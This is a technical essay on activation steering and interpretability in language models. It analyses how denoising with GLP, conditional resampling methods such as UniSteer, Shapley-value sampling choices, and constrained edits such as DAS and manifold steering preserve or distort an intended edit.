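GLP mixes noise into an edited activation and then follows a learned flow back to t = 0. Luo and colleagues tested how this changes the text a model writes, but did not derive how much of the edit remains in the activation. For a few simple distributions, one can calculate this exactly. The calculations below assume a known distribution of natural activations, a denoiser that has learned it perfectly, and a flow with infinitely small steps, so they are idealised and are not measurements of GLP.

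### Gaussian activations

Suppose that standardised natural activations follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Take one of its principal directions and call the natural variance along it λ. After mixing in noise, the variance along that direction is

s² = (1 − t)²λ + t²

For a Gaussian, the flow back only rescales. A value two standard deviations above the mean of the noisy activations ends two standard deviations above the mean of the natural ones, so the flow multiplies every value by √λ / s. An edit of size δ enters the mixture as (1 − t)δ. The share of it that survives is therefore

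S = (1 − t)√λ / √((1 − t)²λ + t²)

The part of an edit that survives is the difference between the corrected activation with the edit and the corrected activation without it, using the same noise for both. The formula is a special case of a result by Wang and Vastola (2024). In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, they solved the flow for Gaussian data and calculated how a disturbance partway through the flow changes the final sample.

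| Natural variance λ | t = 0.1 | t = 0.3 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

At t = 0.5, the noise level GLP uses for steering, an edit keeps 95% of its size along a direction with variance 10, but only 10% along one with variance 0.01. As with PCA, the fraction that survives depends on the direction's natural variance, not on how much later layers use that direction.

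GLP standardises each entry to variance 1, which protects entries with a small natural range but not low-variance combinations of entries. If two entries are nearly always equal, their difference has low variance even though each entry varies a lot, and a later layer may well depend on that difference.

The original content of the activation shrinks by the same factor S, and the noise supplies the rest of the variance. At t = 0.5 and λ = 1, half of the output's variance comes from the original activation and half from the noise. At λ = 0.1, 91% comes from the noise. In low-variance directions, the correction therefore overwrites both the edit and what the network had computed from the prompt.

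S also doesn't depend on the size of the edit. With λ = 1, denoising at t = 0.5 shrinks an edit of 10 standard deviations only to 7.1, which is still far outside the natural range. Shrinking it to 2 would require raising t to about 0.83, and then only 4% of the variance along that direction would come from the original activation. If activations were Gaussian, denoising would be a poor way to correct an edit that is too large, because the noise needed to shrink it would also destroy most of the prompt's information in the same direction.

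How much of an edit survives also depends on how the denoiser samples. With a perfect denoiser, adding new noise at every step, as SDEdit does, amounts to drawing at random from the natural activations that could have produced the noisy one, and the surviving share becomes S². At t = 0.5, this is 0.91, 0.50, 0.09 and 0.01 for the four variances in the table. GLP's deterministic flow preserves more of the edit.

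### Two correlated variables

An edit rarely lies along a single principal direction. Suppose two standardised variables have a correlation of 0.9, and an edit raises the first by 2 and leaves the second alone. The principal directions are the sum of the variables, with variance 1.9, and their difference, with variance 0.1. The edit contains equal parts of both:

(2, 0) = (1, 1) + (1, −1)

At t = 0.5, the first part keeps 81% of its size and the second keeps 30%. The edit therefore comes back, on average, as

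0.81 × (1, 1) + 0.30 × (1, −1) ≈ (1.11, 0.51)

The correction has removed almost half of the change in the target variable and moved the unedited variable by about half a standard deviation. If a later layer reads only the unedited variable, the correction has created an effect that the original edit could not have had. If the layer reads the difference between the two variables, the edit's effect falls from 2 to 0.60.

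The correction works well as judged by Mahalanobis distance, the usual measure of typicality. For an edit that starts at the mean, it reduces the distance of the average result from 4.6 to 1.6, which is ordinary for two variables.

A stronger edit can restore the full change to the first variable, but it also moves the second. Raising the first variable by 3.6 instead of 2 gives (2, 0.91) after correction, so the second variable has moved by almost a standard deviation. Getting exactly (2, 0) back would require putting in (4.55, −2.08), and the result would be as unnatural as the original edit. (2, 0) is unnatural because it changes only one of two variables that nearly always move together, so any correction has to reduce the first change or add to the second.

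Whether the correction preserved the edit depends on the edit's purpose. If the researcher wanted to raise the first variable and had no view about the second, (2, 0.91) is a reasonable outcome, perhaps even better than (2, 0). If the researcher wanted to find out what the first variable does by itself, the correction prevents that by changing the second variable too.

The same calculation works for any number of variables. One estimates the covariance matrix of standardised natural activations, finds its principal directions uᵢ and variances λᵢ, and adds up the surviving parts:

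surviving edit = Σ S(λᵢ)(uᵢ · δ)uᵢ

This requires no denoiser, so a researcher could use it to predict which steering vectors a given noise level would weaken or rotate most.

### A variable with two values

Many of the variables that researchers edit are closer to a choice between alternatives than to a point on a scale. Suppose that a variable is always either −2 or +2, each half the time. An edit adds δ to a value of −2, and mixing in noise gives

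(1 − t)(δ − 2) + tε

By symmetry, the flow takes every positive value to +2 and every negative value to −2. Writing Φ for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below a given number, the edited activation ends at +2 with probability

Φ((1 − t)(δ − 2) / t)

| Size of edit | t = 0.3 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.1% | 2% | 20% |
| 1 | 1% | 16% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
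| 3 | 99% | 84% | 67% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 98% | 80% |

The correction moves every edited activation to one of two natural values. An edit of 1 covers a quarter of the distance between them. At t = 0.5, 16% of the edited activations move all the way to the other value, and the rest return to where they started. The average change, compared with unedited activations that went through the same correction, is 0.54, which could be misread as about half of the edit surviving in every run.

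Rounding is useful when an edit overshoots. An edit of 8 takes the variable from −2 to 6, and the correction returns it to +2, keeping the intended change and removing only the excess. In the Gaussian case, an edit that is too large stays too large after correction. But rounding makes it impossible to study intermediate strengths. A researcher who gradually increases an edit and sees the output switch suddenly might mistake a threshold in the correction for one in the network.

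Denoising is more likely to undo an edit to a rare value. Suppose the variable is +2 only 1% of the time. In one dimension, the paths of the flow cannot cross, so the flow must send exactly the top 1% of noisy natural values to +2. At t = 0.5, this moves the cut-off from 0 to 0.48. An edit of 4, which puts the variable exactly at +2, now fails about 15% of the time instead of 2%, even though +2 is a natural value. The denoiser has learned that −2 is much more common, so it treats some of the evidence for +2 as noise. This bias could matter for steering, which often targets behaviour that is rare in ordinary text.

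### Removing attacks from images

Researchers in image recognition use almost the same procedure for the opposite purpose, to remove an edit. An adversarial example is an image with small edits, often invisible to people, that make a classifier mislabel it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds a little noise to such an image and denoises it before classification.

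On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the reported accuracy under attack with denoising was 70.6%, compared with 65.2% for the best earlier method that used the same type of classifier and no extra training data. Adding more noise steadily lowered accuracy on clean images. Accuracy under attack first rose and then fell, because high noise removed both the attack and the features that identified the object.

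Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as noise increases, which helps a defence. Applied to activations, the same theorem means that noise gradually removes the evidence of an edit. The theorem is about whole distributions and does not guarantee that an individual image keeps its class. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a distribution that has peaks at −1 and 1, where denoising can return a sample to the wrong peak. Its method sets a minimum and maximum distance between the purified image and the input, to remove the attack but keep the content. There is no equally simple rule for edited activations, because distance from h + δ does not separate the intended change from its side effects.

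Purification experiments also partly test the Gaussian calculation. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) purified many slightly different versions of the same CIFAR-10 image. With the random noise fixed, the versions' average distance from their centre fell from 1.00 to 0.24, so about a quarter of each perturbation survived. Their measurements also agreed with the theory that denoising mainly shrinks perturbations in directions where natural images vary little and mostly preserves those in other directions.

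But purification moved attacked images further from the clean originals, increasing the distance from 1.08 to 3.64, because denoising added changes of its own. The choice of noise accounted for about 170 times as much variance in the output as the choice of perturbation did. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from maps of how purifiers respond to small changes: purification usually suppresses or redirects a perturbation and rarely restores the original image. Denoising also redirected the edit of two correlated variables. Steering vectors are far larger than these perturbations, so the ratio of 170 will not carry over to them, but a small edit to an activation could easily disappear among the random changes.

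The sampling method affected the results as the calculation predicts. Nie and colleagues found that a deterministic flow was only 39.9% accurate under attack, although it was slightly more accurate on clean images than the version with noise at every step. They attributed the gap under attack to randomness, which makes a defence harder to attack. Randomness probably explains much of the gap, but Yuezhang and Wei still found one when the attacker knew the noise, with 10.9% accuracy for a deterministic sampler and 23.7% for a random one. The deterministic sampler also preserved more of the perturbations at all five noise levels they tested.

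Yuezhang and Wei cite two later evaluations with stronger attacks, in which DiffPure's accuracy was about 46%, and a third that controlled the randomness, in which it was 16.8%. The original figure was 70.6%. An attacker who can search through the purifier finds perturbations that survive it. The same is probably true of edits to activations. If a method such as DAS trained a direction with the denoiser in place, it could find one that passes through almost intact, and its survival would not be evidence that the edit was natural.

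### Real activations and learned denoisers

Edits survive differently under the two idealised distributions, even when the variances are equal. A variable that takes the values −2 and +2 equally often has a variance of 4, for which the Gaussian formula predicts that 89% of any edit survives at t = 0.5. But denoising usually removes an edit of 1 and almost always preserves an edit of 4 in full. Variance alone is therefore not enough to predict what happens to a particular edit, and the estimate from the covariance matrix is at best a first approximation.

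Real denoisers seem to combine both kinds of behaviour. Wang and Vastola compared three image diffusion models with the exact solution for a Gaussian that had the same mean and covariance as the training images. The Gaussian explained more than 99% of the variance in the models' denoising directions at most noise levels, but a mixture of several Gaussians fitted better at low noise. Every correction ends at low noise, so GLP might treat the broad features of an edit roughly as the formula predicts and pull the details towards the nearest cluster. However, nobody has established that activations resemble images in this respect, and the change from one behaviour to the other could occur at a quite different noise level.

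A more basic problem is that the formula may not hold for strong edits. GLP learns only from noisy versions of natural activations. With λ = 1 and t = 0.5, an edit of 10 standard deviations produces a noisy activation about 7 standard deviations from the mean of those the denoiser was trained on. The formula assumes that the denoiser extrapolates correctly that far, but a neural network may not. This assumption is least safe for strong steering, which is where GLP mainly helps. The denoiser might remove much more of the edit than the formula predicts, leave more of it, or move the activation somewhere unrelated.

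A denoiser may also learn low-variance directions worst. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) finds that diffusion models learn high-variance directions first and low-variance directions last, and confirms this in experiments with MLP denoisers, the same type of network as GLP. If training stops before GLP has learned the variance along some direction, the share of an edit that survives there could be higher or lower than S. A larger or longer-trained GLP would not necessarily preserve more of an edit, because even a perfect denoiser removes most of an edit in low-variance directions.

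Some evidence suggests that directions with higher variance tend to matter more to later layers of a language model. Replacing natural activations with GLP's corrected versions raised the loss of Llama 8B Base by only 0.05, and the rise should have been much larger if later layers relied mostly on low-variance directions. But that figure is an average over ordinary text. Denoising could completely erase a variable that matters for one token in a thousand and barely change the average, and an experiment on a specific mechanism may well study such a variable.

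## Resampling the activation given the intended change

GLP has no information about the purpose of an edit, so it weakens an intended change as much as an equally unusual side effect. Conditional resampling takes the intended value as given and draws an activation that is typical of those with that value.

### What the condition holds fixed

A sampler can draw from one of three distributions:

p(h)

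p(h | target value)

p(h | target value, preserved context)

Suppose a model is writing about a railway in a neutral tone, and a researcher wants the text to be positive. Three standardised numbers describe the activation: sentiment, enthusiasm and topic. Sentiment and enthusiasm have a correlation of 0.9 in ordinary text, and topic is independent of both. The unedited activation is (0, 0, −1), and the edit sets sentiment to 2.

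| Condition | Sentiment | Enthusiasm | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | any | any | any |
| Sentiment = 2 | 2 | 1.8 ± 0.44 | any |
| Sentiment = 2, topic = −1 | 2 | 1.8 ± 0.44 | −1 |
| Sentiment = 2, topic = −1, enthusiasm = 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

An unconditioned draw can undo the edit. Conditioning on sentiment preserves the edit but may replace the railway with any other subject. Conditioning on the topic as well keeps the railway, but enthusiasm still rises to about 1.8, because text that positive is nearly always enthusiastic. If the researcher also fixes enthusiasm, nothing is left to draw, and the result is the uncorrected edit, with enthusiasm about four standard deviations below the value expected at that sentiment.

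Denoising at t = 0.5 reduced the same intended change of 2 in the first variable to an average of 1.11 and changed the correlated second variable by an average of 0.51. Conditional resampling keeps the full change of 2 but moves the second variable by 1.8.

### Drawing from real activations

The simplest conditional sampler records activations from many prompts and picks one at random from those with the required value. Causal scrubbing, a method for testing claims about a network's mechanism, works this way. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines the method's central step as replacing an activation with one from another input that agrees on a high-level variable. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the example of a component that only detects whether the input is even. Replacing its activation on one even input with its activation on another should leave the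 output unchanged.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) applied this to a network that looks for cheese in a maze. The hypothesis was that 11 channels in one layer track the cheese's position. Replacing their values with those from another maze hardly changed the network's behaviour if the cheese was in the same place, but changed it significantly if the cheese was elsewhere. The second kind of replacement is an edit by conditional resampling. The network had produced every inserted value itself, but the other channels still came from the original maze, so the whole activation could be unnatural.

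The number of matching real activations falls quickly as the researcher preserves more context. If 20 independent yes-or-no facts have to match, and each is true half the time, only about one prompt in a million will match them all. A learned sampler can generalise from prompts that match only partly, but its samples are then approximations.

### UniSteer: editing under a description

*UniSteer* learns the distribution of activations given a written description, such as "Be helpful". Its training examples pair activations from about 270,000 labelled texts with descriptions of those texts' traits, concepts or formatting rules. A small frozen language model encodes the description for the flow model, which also receives the layer and token position.

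The paper measures time from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a natural activation, the reverse of GLP. Converted to GLP's noise level t, the training loss is the same as GLP's, except that the predicted velocity v(z, t, c) also depends on the description c. The editing procedure differs more:

1. Start from the unedited activation and follow the flow up to noise level t under a description of the source.
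2. Follow the flow back to 0 under a description of the target.
3. Insert the result at the middle layer of the language model.

In the paper, "edit strength" means the noise level t reached in the first step. Changing the description makes the edit, so there is no separate δ to correct.

*UniSteer* also adds no random noise. If the source and target descriptions are the same, the second step retraces the first, so an exact flow has no zero-dose drift. The method introduces some error because it takes between 1 and 30 finite steps up to noise level t. Its text classifier seems to depend on that error. To decide whether a text is toxic, the classifier runs an activation to a higher noise level and back under each candidate label, then picks the label with the smaller reconstruction error. An exact flow would give zero error for both labels, but the classifier was 80–85% accurate on the three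 language models tested, so the numerical error apparently contains information about how well a description fits.

### How far the activation moves

The Gaussian calculation from the previous section shows what such an edit preserves. Suppose that the activations for the source and target descriptions have the same covariance and different means. With a perfect flow, the edited activation along any principal direction is

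h + (1 − S)(μ_target − μ_source)

where S is the share of an edit that would survive GLP's denoising at the same noise level. At t = 1, S is 0 and this is ordinary difference-in-means steering. At t = 0.5, the activation moves by 29% of the difference in means where the natural variance is 1, by 90% where it is 0.01 and by 5% where it is 10. Whatever distinguishes h from the source mean stays intact, unlike in GLP, which replaces part of it with noise.

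But the difference in means includes whatever usually accompanies the target. If the positive training texts are also enthusiastic, the edit increases enthusiasm as well as positivity. The descriptions don't list the facts about the prompt that should stay fixed, so *UniSteer* preserves context only by starting from h.

The method also uses guidance, a standard way to strengthen the effect of a description. In its usual form, guidance replaces the velocity v(z, t, c) with

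v(z, t, no description) + w [v(z, t, c) − v(z, t, no description)]

At w = 1, this is the learned conditional flow. A larger w exaggerates whatever distinguishes the description from average text. *UniSteer* tried values of w from 5 to 30 on most benchmarks and from 50 to 70 on AxBench. In the Gaussian case, suppose the natural variance is 1, the source is average text and guidance applies to the second step. Then w = 10 at t = 0.5 moves the activation by 2.9 times the difference in means, and the AxBench settings move it by 22 to 31 times that difference.

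These figures are only illustrative because real activations aren't Gaussian. Still, when w is above 1, the result is no longer a sample from p(h | target description), and strong guidance could push it off the manifold, as strong steering does. The paper doesn't test whether the edited activations are typical.

### UniSteer's results

The experiments used Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, all trained to follow instructions. These are the results for the largest model:

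| Benchmark | Score | Noise level t | Unsteered | Best other steering method | UniSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | evil, sycophantic and hallucinating traits, 0–100 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 80.7 | 81.8 |
| TruthfulQA | true and informative answers, % | 0.5 | 85.9 | 87.7 | 90.8 |
| AxBench | concept, relevance and fluency, 0–2 | 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| RECAST-5 | answers that obey up to 5 rules, % | 0.1 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 21.5 |
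| RECAST-10 | answers that obey up to 10 rules, % | 0.1 | 10.4 | 11.5 | 13.1 |

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, *UniSteer* led the persona test by a much larger margin, scoring 77.7 against 54.7 for the next best method. Other methods did better than *UniSteer* on TruthfulQA for both smaller models and on AxBench for Llama. *UniSteer* used one flow model per language model for all of these tasks, whereas the other methods had to be fitted separately for each trait, concept or type of rule. The comparison did not include GLP.

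The persona score excludes answers with a coherence score of 40 or less, so it doesn't penalise an edit for making some answers incoherent. AxBench is more informative about side effects because its score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that ignores the instruction scores badly even if its other ratings are high. *UniSteer*'s gains on AxBench are some evidence that it keeps the request largely intact, but not that it leaves correlated variables unchanged.

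In one analysis, the descriptions specified how an answer should start, and the edits pointed more towards the corresponding difference-in-means direction at the first tokens than at later ones. This suggests that *UniSteer* adapts the edit to the token's position, though the analysis didn't measure movement in other directions.

The only ablations vary the guidance scale on RECAST and trace the trade-off between the evil trait and coherence. On RECAST-5, guidance did not consistently improve Qwen2.5-7B, and the paper suggests that editing can disturb a model that already follows the rules. Testing a wrong source description, or random noise in place of the first step, would help show how much the inversion contributes to preserving context.

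A conditional flow can also edit an activation without passing through noise. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) starts the flow at the unedited activation and conditions it on a description of the concept. The aim is fluent text that shows the concept. This formulation alone doesn't require the flow to end at a typical activation.

### Redrawing one concept at a time

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) resamples individual concepts and keeps the rest of the representation. The method adds an encoder that turns a frozen network's last hidden layer into one vector for each concept, such as "climb" or "left turn". The vector's length represents whether the concept is present, and its direction represents how the concept appears in this context. A new output layer, the head, receives only these vectors.

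For each concept j, an invertible flow learns the distribution of its vector M_j given the input X and a label c_j, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. To get a counterfactual vector, the researchers flip the label and draw

M̃_j ~ p(M_j | 1 − c_j, X)

They replace M_j with this draw and leave the other concept vectors unchanged, so the method conditions on all the other concepts as well as the new value and the original input.

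Two of the assumptions matter most here. The first is that nothing outside the concept vectors affects both them and the output, which holds by construction because the head receives only those vectors. The second is that the counterfactual draws lie within the range that can occur for the given input. This is harder to accept because the encoder is deterministic. Each input produces exactly one vector per concept, so the flow has to extrapolate from similar inputs with the opposite label.

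The draws can also create impossible combinations. In the driving task, exactly one of "straight", "left" and "right" applies at any time, so drawing an active "left" vector while "straight" remains active gives the head two concepts that never occur together. As in coordinate patching, each vector may be typical on its own even though the combination is new.

Rountree and colleagues use the draws in training. One loss penalises the head if its output changes when an absent concept's vector becomes active. This is meant to keep absent concepts from having an effect, but it also trains the head to ignore edits that switch a concept on. That would be a drawback for anyone wanting to control the network through its concepts. Three other losses, which don't use the flow, encourage the present concepts to account for the output.

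The main measure is the share of the total effect on the output that comes from concepts labelled as present:

| Task | All four losses | Same architecture without them | Earlier concept network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Driving | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the architecture. Ablations with a larger encoder isolate the effect of the flow's samples. Used alone, the loss based on these samples raised the share from 89.2% to 91.9% for aircraft control, which is well within the uncertainty, and from 63.5% to 77.2% for driving. But for driving, the three other losses reached 76.2% without the flow and 75.3% with it.

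Adding a placebo concept to the aircraft task gave a harder test. A placebo should carry almost none of the effect, but this one carried 98.2% without the four losses and 28.2% with them. That is a large improvement, though the placebo's share is still too high.

To measure these shares, Rountree and colleagues took concept vectors from similar real inputs with a different label, rather than using the flow. They swapped mutually exclusive concepts together so that the labels always formed a combination found in the data. They then averaged each concept's effect over every order in which the concepts could change. This average is a Shapley value, which is central to a long dispute about conditional sampling.

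### Credit for a variable the network never uses

Shapley values divide a model's output among its input features. To compute them, one reveals the features one at a time in a random order, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages these changes over all orders. This requires filling in the features not yet revealed. *Marginal* sampling draws them from their joint distribution, ignoring the revealed features, while *conditional* sampling draws them from their distribution given the revealed features.

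In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) object to conditional sampling with a short example. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where the two features are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. The function does not depend on x₂, but under conditional sampling, revealing that x₂ = 1 also reveals that x₁ = 1, so the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1. For the input (1, 1), conditional sampling gives each feature a credit of 0.25, while marginal sampling gives 0.5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

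The same happens when a researcher resamples an activation. If the researcher sets x₂ to 1 and draws x₁ to match, the output changes, and the experiment appears to show that the network uses x₂. In the railway example, later layers might respond only to enthusiasm, but resampling for positive sentiment would still change the output because it raises enthusiasm by 1.8.

Janzing and colleagues argue that the question is causal. Setting an input to a value breaks its dependence on the other inputs, so those should keep their usual distribution. The relevant causal relation is between the algorithm's inputs and its output, not among the features in the world. The argument applies even more directly to activations, because a researcher can actually set part of one. The numbers at one layer and position come from earlier computations and don't cause one another, so changing one leaves the others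 unchanged.

The best reply is that marginal sampling tests the model on inputs it wasn't trained on. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, trained an outlier detector on points with 20 features. In normal points, all the features were noisy copies of one binary value, while in outliers the first five copied the opposite value. The detector was 100% accurate, and a correct explanation of an outlier should give the most credit to those five features. Explanations based on marginal sampling failed this test in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise and two-thirds at the highest, while those based on conditional sampling failed far less often. Marginal sampling had created outliers of its own by combining features from different points, much as an edit can activate a hidden pathway.

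Neither side's experiments settle the matter, because each side defines the correct answer as the kind its own method is designed to give. Janzing and colleagues tested linear functions and defined a feature's true credit as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is the marginal Shapley value. Frye and colleagues defined the true explanation by how they generated the data.

Frye and colleagues also note that conditional sampling gives the same explanation for any two models that agree on all natural inputs. They trained a network to predict income from census data, then fine-tuned it to suppress its dependence on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. Marginal sampling attributed no importance to sex in the second network, while conditional sampling produced similar explanations for both. This similarity is an advantage when auditing for discrimination,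 because the second network could still infer sex from other features.

Conditional sampling cannot distinguish between two networks that produce the same outputs in different ways, which is a serious limitation for claims about mechanism. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) describes this problem in causal scrubbing, which can give a perfect score to two explanations that predict the same outputs but different internal steps.

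Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then let hypothetical applicants change the features with the highest Shapley values. Applicants who used marginal values lowered their predicted risk far more, because conditional values gave credit to features that the model didn't use. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional values found more of the 40 genes, because they also gave credit to genes that the model had left out.

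By this standard, conditional resampling suits control, because someone who wants positive text probably doesn't mind if it is also enthusiastic. An explanation should be true to the model, and Chen and colleagues say the same of most explainable AI. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also recommends marginal sampling for discovering mechanisms. Recent versions of the widely used TreeSHAP software use marginal sampling by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). But this advice doesn't make unnatural activations safe. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the main risks of activation patching include moving correlated variables together and creating hidden states outside the natural distribution.

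*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a compromise that uses known causal relations to separate a feature's direct effect from its indirect effects. Applied to an edit, this would let a variable change only if the edited variable causes it. Within a single layer, the edited variable causes no others, so the compromise has the same result as leaving them all fixed. It could still help if sentiment at one layer causes enthusiasm at a later one, because the researcher could then edit sentiment at the earlier layer and let the network compute the enthusiasm.

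Chen and colleagues suggest describing the input by independent factors, for which the two kinds of sampling give the same results. When variables are correlated, repeated conditional draws can separate some of their effects. In the railway example, every draw has a sentiment of 2, but enthusiasm varies with a standard deviation of 0.44. Because sentiment is constant, if the output rises and falls with enthusiasm across these draws, later layers are responding to enthusiasm or to something that varies with it.

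Resampling depends on an accurate sampler, and learned samplers can be quite inaccurate. On a small dataset where Frye and colleagues could calculate the exact conditional distribution, their learned sampler removed only about half of the excess error of marginal sampling. Resampling also requires some natural variation to remain given the intended change. In the example of Janzing and colleagues, the two features are always equal, so only an unnatural input can reveal which one the function uses.

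## Constraining the edit instead of correcting it afterwards

Several methods choose the edit so that the edited activation h + δ is already close to natural activations, rather than using a second model to correct whatever edit it receives. Some restrict which directions the edit can change, while others restrict its path or strength.

### Training an edit towards natural targets

DAS learns which directions to swap between two runs. If P projects onto those directions, the edited activation is

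ĥ = h_target + P(h_source − h_target)

Ordinary DAS chooses P only by whether the network then gives the intended answer. Grant and colleagues add a counterfactual latent (CL) loss, which also compares ĥ with natural activations. For each edit, they collect natural activations in which every variable has the value it should have after the edit, and average them to get a target vector h_CL. The loss is

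L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

They multiply it by a weight ε and add it to the usual DAS loss.

The target h_CL is the mean of the distribution that a conditional sampler would draw from. In the railway example, if the researcher lists sentiment and topic as the variables, h_CL is (2, 1.8, −1). The loss is therefore lower for edits that raise enthusiasm along with sentiment.

The toy network of Makelov and colleagues shows how such a target can help. For an input x, its hidden values are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. When we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, h_CL is (5, 0, 5).

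| Direction swapped | Result | Output | CL loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second values equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 11.6 |
| Third value only | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 7.6 |
| First and third values equally | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | −0.5 |

All three swaps give the right output, so ordinary DAS has no basis for choosing among them. The CL loss ranks the misleading swap last, whereas distance from the nearest natural activation ranks it ahead of the genuine one. But the swap with the lowest CL loss includes the first value, which the network ignores. The CL loss can steer DAS away from hidden pathways, but it can't identify which of several correlated natural values the network uses.

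Averaging is also risky. In Grant and colleagues' small circuit, the average class A activation lies exactly on the decision threshold, so an edit that produced this average would fail. The risk is smaller than with projection onto the hull, because training adjusts only P and cannot move every edited activation to the average, and because the DAS loss penalises edits that fail.

Grant and colleagues first tested the loss on Boundless DAS in the 7-billion-parameter model. The task involves continuous values, so few activations in the dataset had exactly the values required for an edit. They therefore had to generate a matching prompt for every edit. When ε was small, the edits stayed as accurate as before and their EMD from natural activations fell.

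They then built a synthetic dataset of activations with 18 entries. Two entries encode ten classes by combining two values of one feature with five of another, and the other 16 contain only noise. They trained a small network to classify these activations and learned the swap with either the DAS loss alone or a modified CL loss alone. The modified loss compares only the part of the activation assigned to each variable, so it ignores the noise entries. EMD along the two features was 0.032 with the DAS loss, more than four times the 0.007 with the CL loss, although accuracy was nearly perfect with both (99.7% and 99.9%).

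The out-of-distribution test is more informative because a swap that exploits a quirk of one network will probably fail in another. Grant and colleagues split the classes into a dense and a sparse cluster, trained a separate network and a separate swap on each, and tested each swap on the other cluster. Swaps trained with the CL loss transferred better, and across 30 runs, EMD in training explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on the other cluster. This correlation doesn't establish that lower EMD caused the better transfer, since the choice of loss could have affected both.

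Grant and colleagues warn that reducing the distance does not rule out hidden pathways, which fits Liu and Chen's findings with planted pathways.

### Following a curve

Steering in a straight line can take activations outside their natural region even when the start and end points are inside it. Suppose the activations for the seven weekdays are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. The straight line from Monday to Thursday passes about 0.22 from the centre, far from the activations for any weekday. A path around the circle goes through Tuesday and Wednesday instead.

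*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* applies this idea to Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers reduced activations at layer 28 to 64 dimensions with PCA, averaged the ones that shared a correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve s through the averages. To steer from h₀ to h₁, they find the positions u₀ and u₁ of the two points along the curve and interpolate between the positions:

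- Straight line: (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁
- Curve: s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

The main tasks were questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", with versions for months, letters and ages. At 50 points along each path, the researchers measured how far the model's answer probabilities p were from the nearest point q on a second curve, fitted to the unedited model's answers. The distance, −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), is zero when p and q are the same. For weekdays, the total distance was 0.93 along the straight path and 0.34 along the curved path. For ages, it was 13.49 and 5.21. Across the four tasks, the total was 2.8 times lower on average along the curved path.

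In a reverse test, the researchers chose a path through natural answer distributions and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring them to lie near the fitted curve. The activations they found followed the curve better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. This is good evidence that the curve matters to later layers and is not just a summary of the activations.

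Another experiment tested whether steering can change one variable without changing a second. The model read random walks on a 5 × 5 grid whose squares were named with arbitrary words, and the researchers fitted a surface to its activations. Moving along one coordinate of the surface changed the predicted row and mostly preserved the column, and the other coordinate did the reverse. The method also worked in a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Steering along the fitted curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering in a straight line blurred the car and then made it jump.

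None of these tests measures how much of the prompt's information the edit preserves. According to *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, the edit replaces the activation's 64-dimensional component with the point on the curve and keeps the rest. Anything else the prompt contributed to those 64 dimensions is lost, even if the edit steers from Tuesday to Tuesday. This loss does little harm when the model only has to name a day, but it could do more in the middle of a paragraph.

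A curve can also supply just the change. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) learns a curve γ for text-to-image models, along with an encoder e that gives an activation's position on it. The edited activation is

h + γ(e(h) + α) − γ(e(h))

This edit returns h exactly at α = 0 and reduces to ordinary steering if the curve is straight. It preserves the difference between h and its point on the curve. The result can still be unnatural if that difference is typical at one end of the curve but not at the other.

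Manifold steering needs a label for every activation, and someone has to specify the order of the answers and whether they form a cycle. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* removes most of these requirements. It trains an encoder so that distances between encoded activations match distances between the model's answer distributions, then searches for the shortest path under the learned distance. No prompt needs a label, but someone still has to list the possible answers. The paper reran the four tasks and measured the same kind of distance from natural outputs:

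| Task | Possible answers | Straight line | Labelled curve | Learned distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 12 | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 22 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 91 | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

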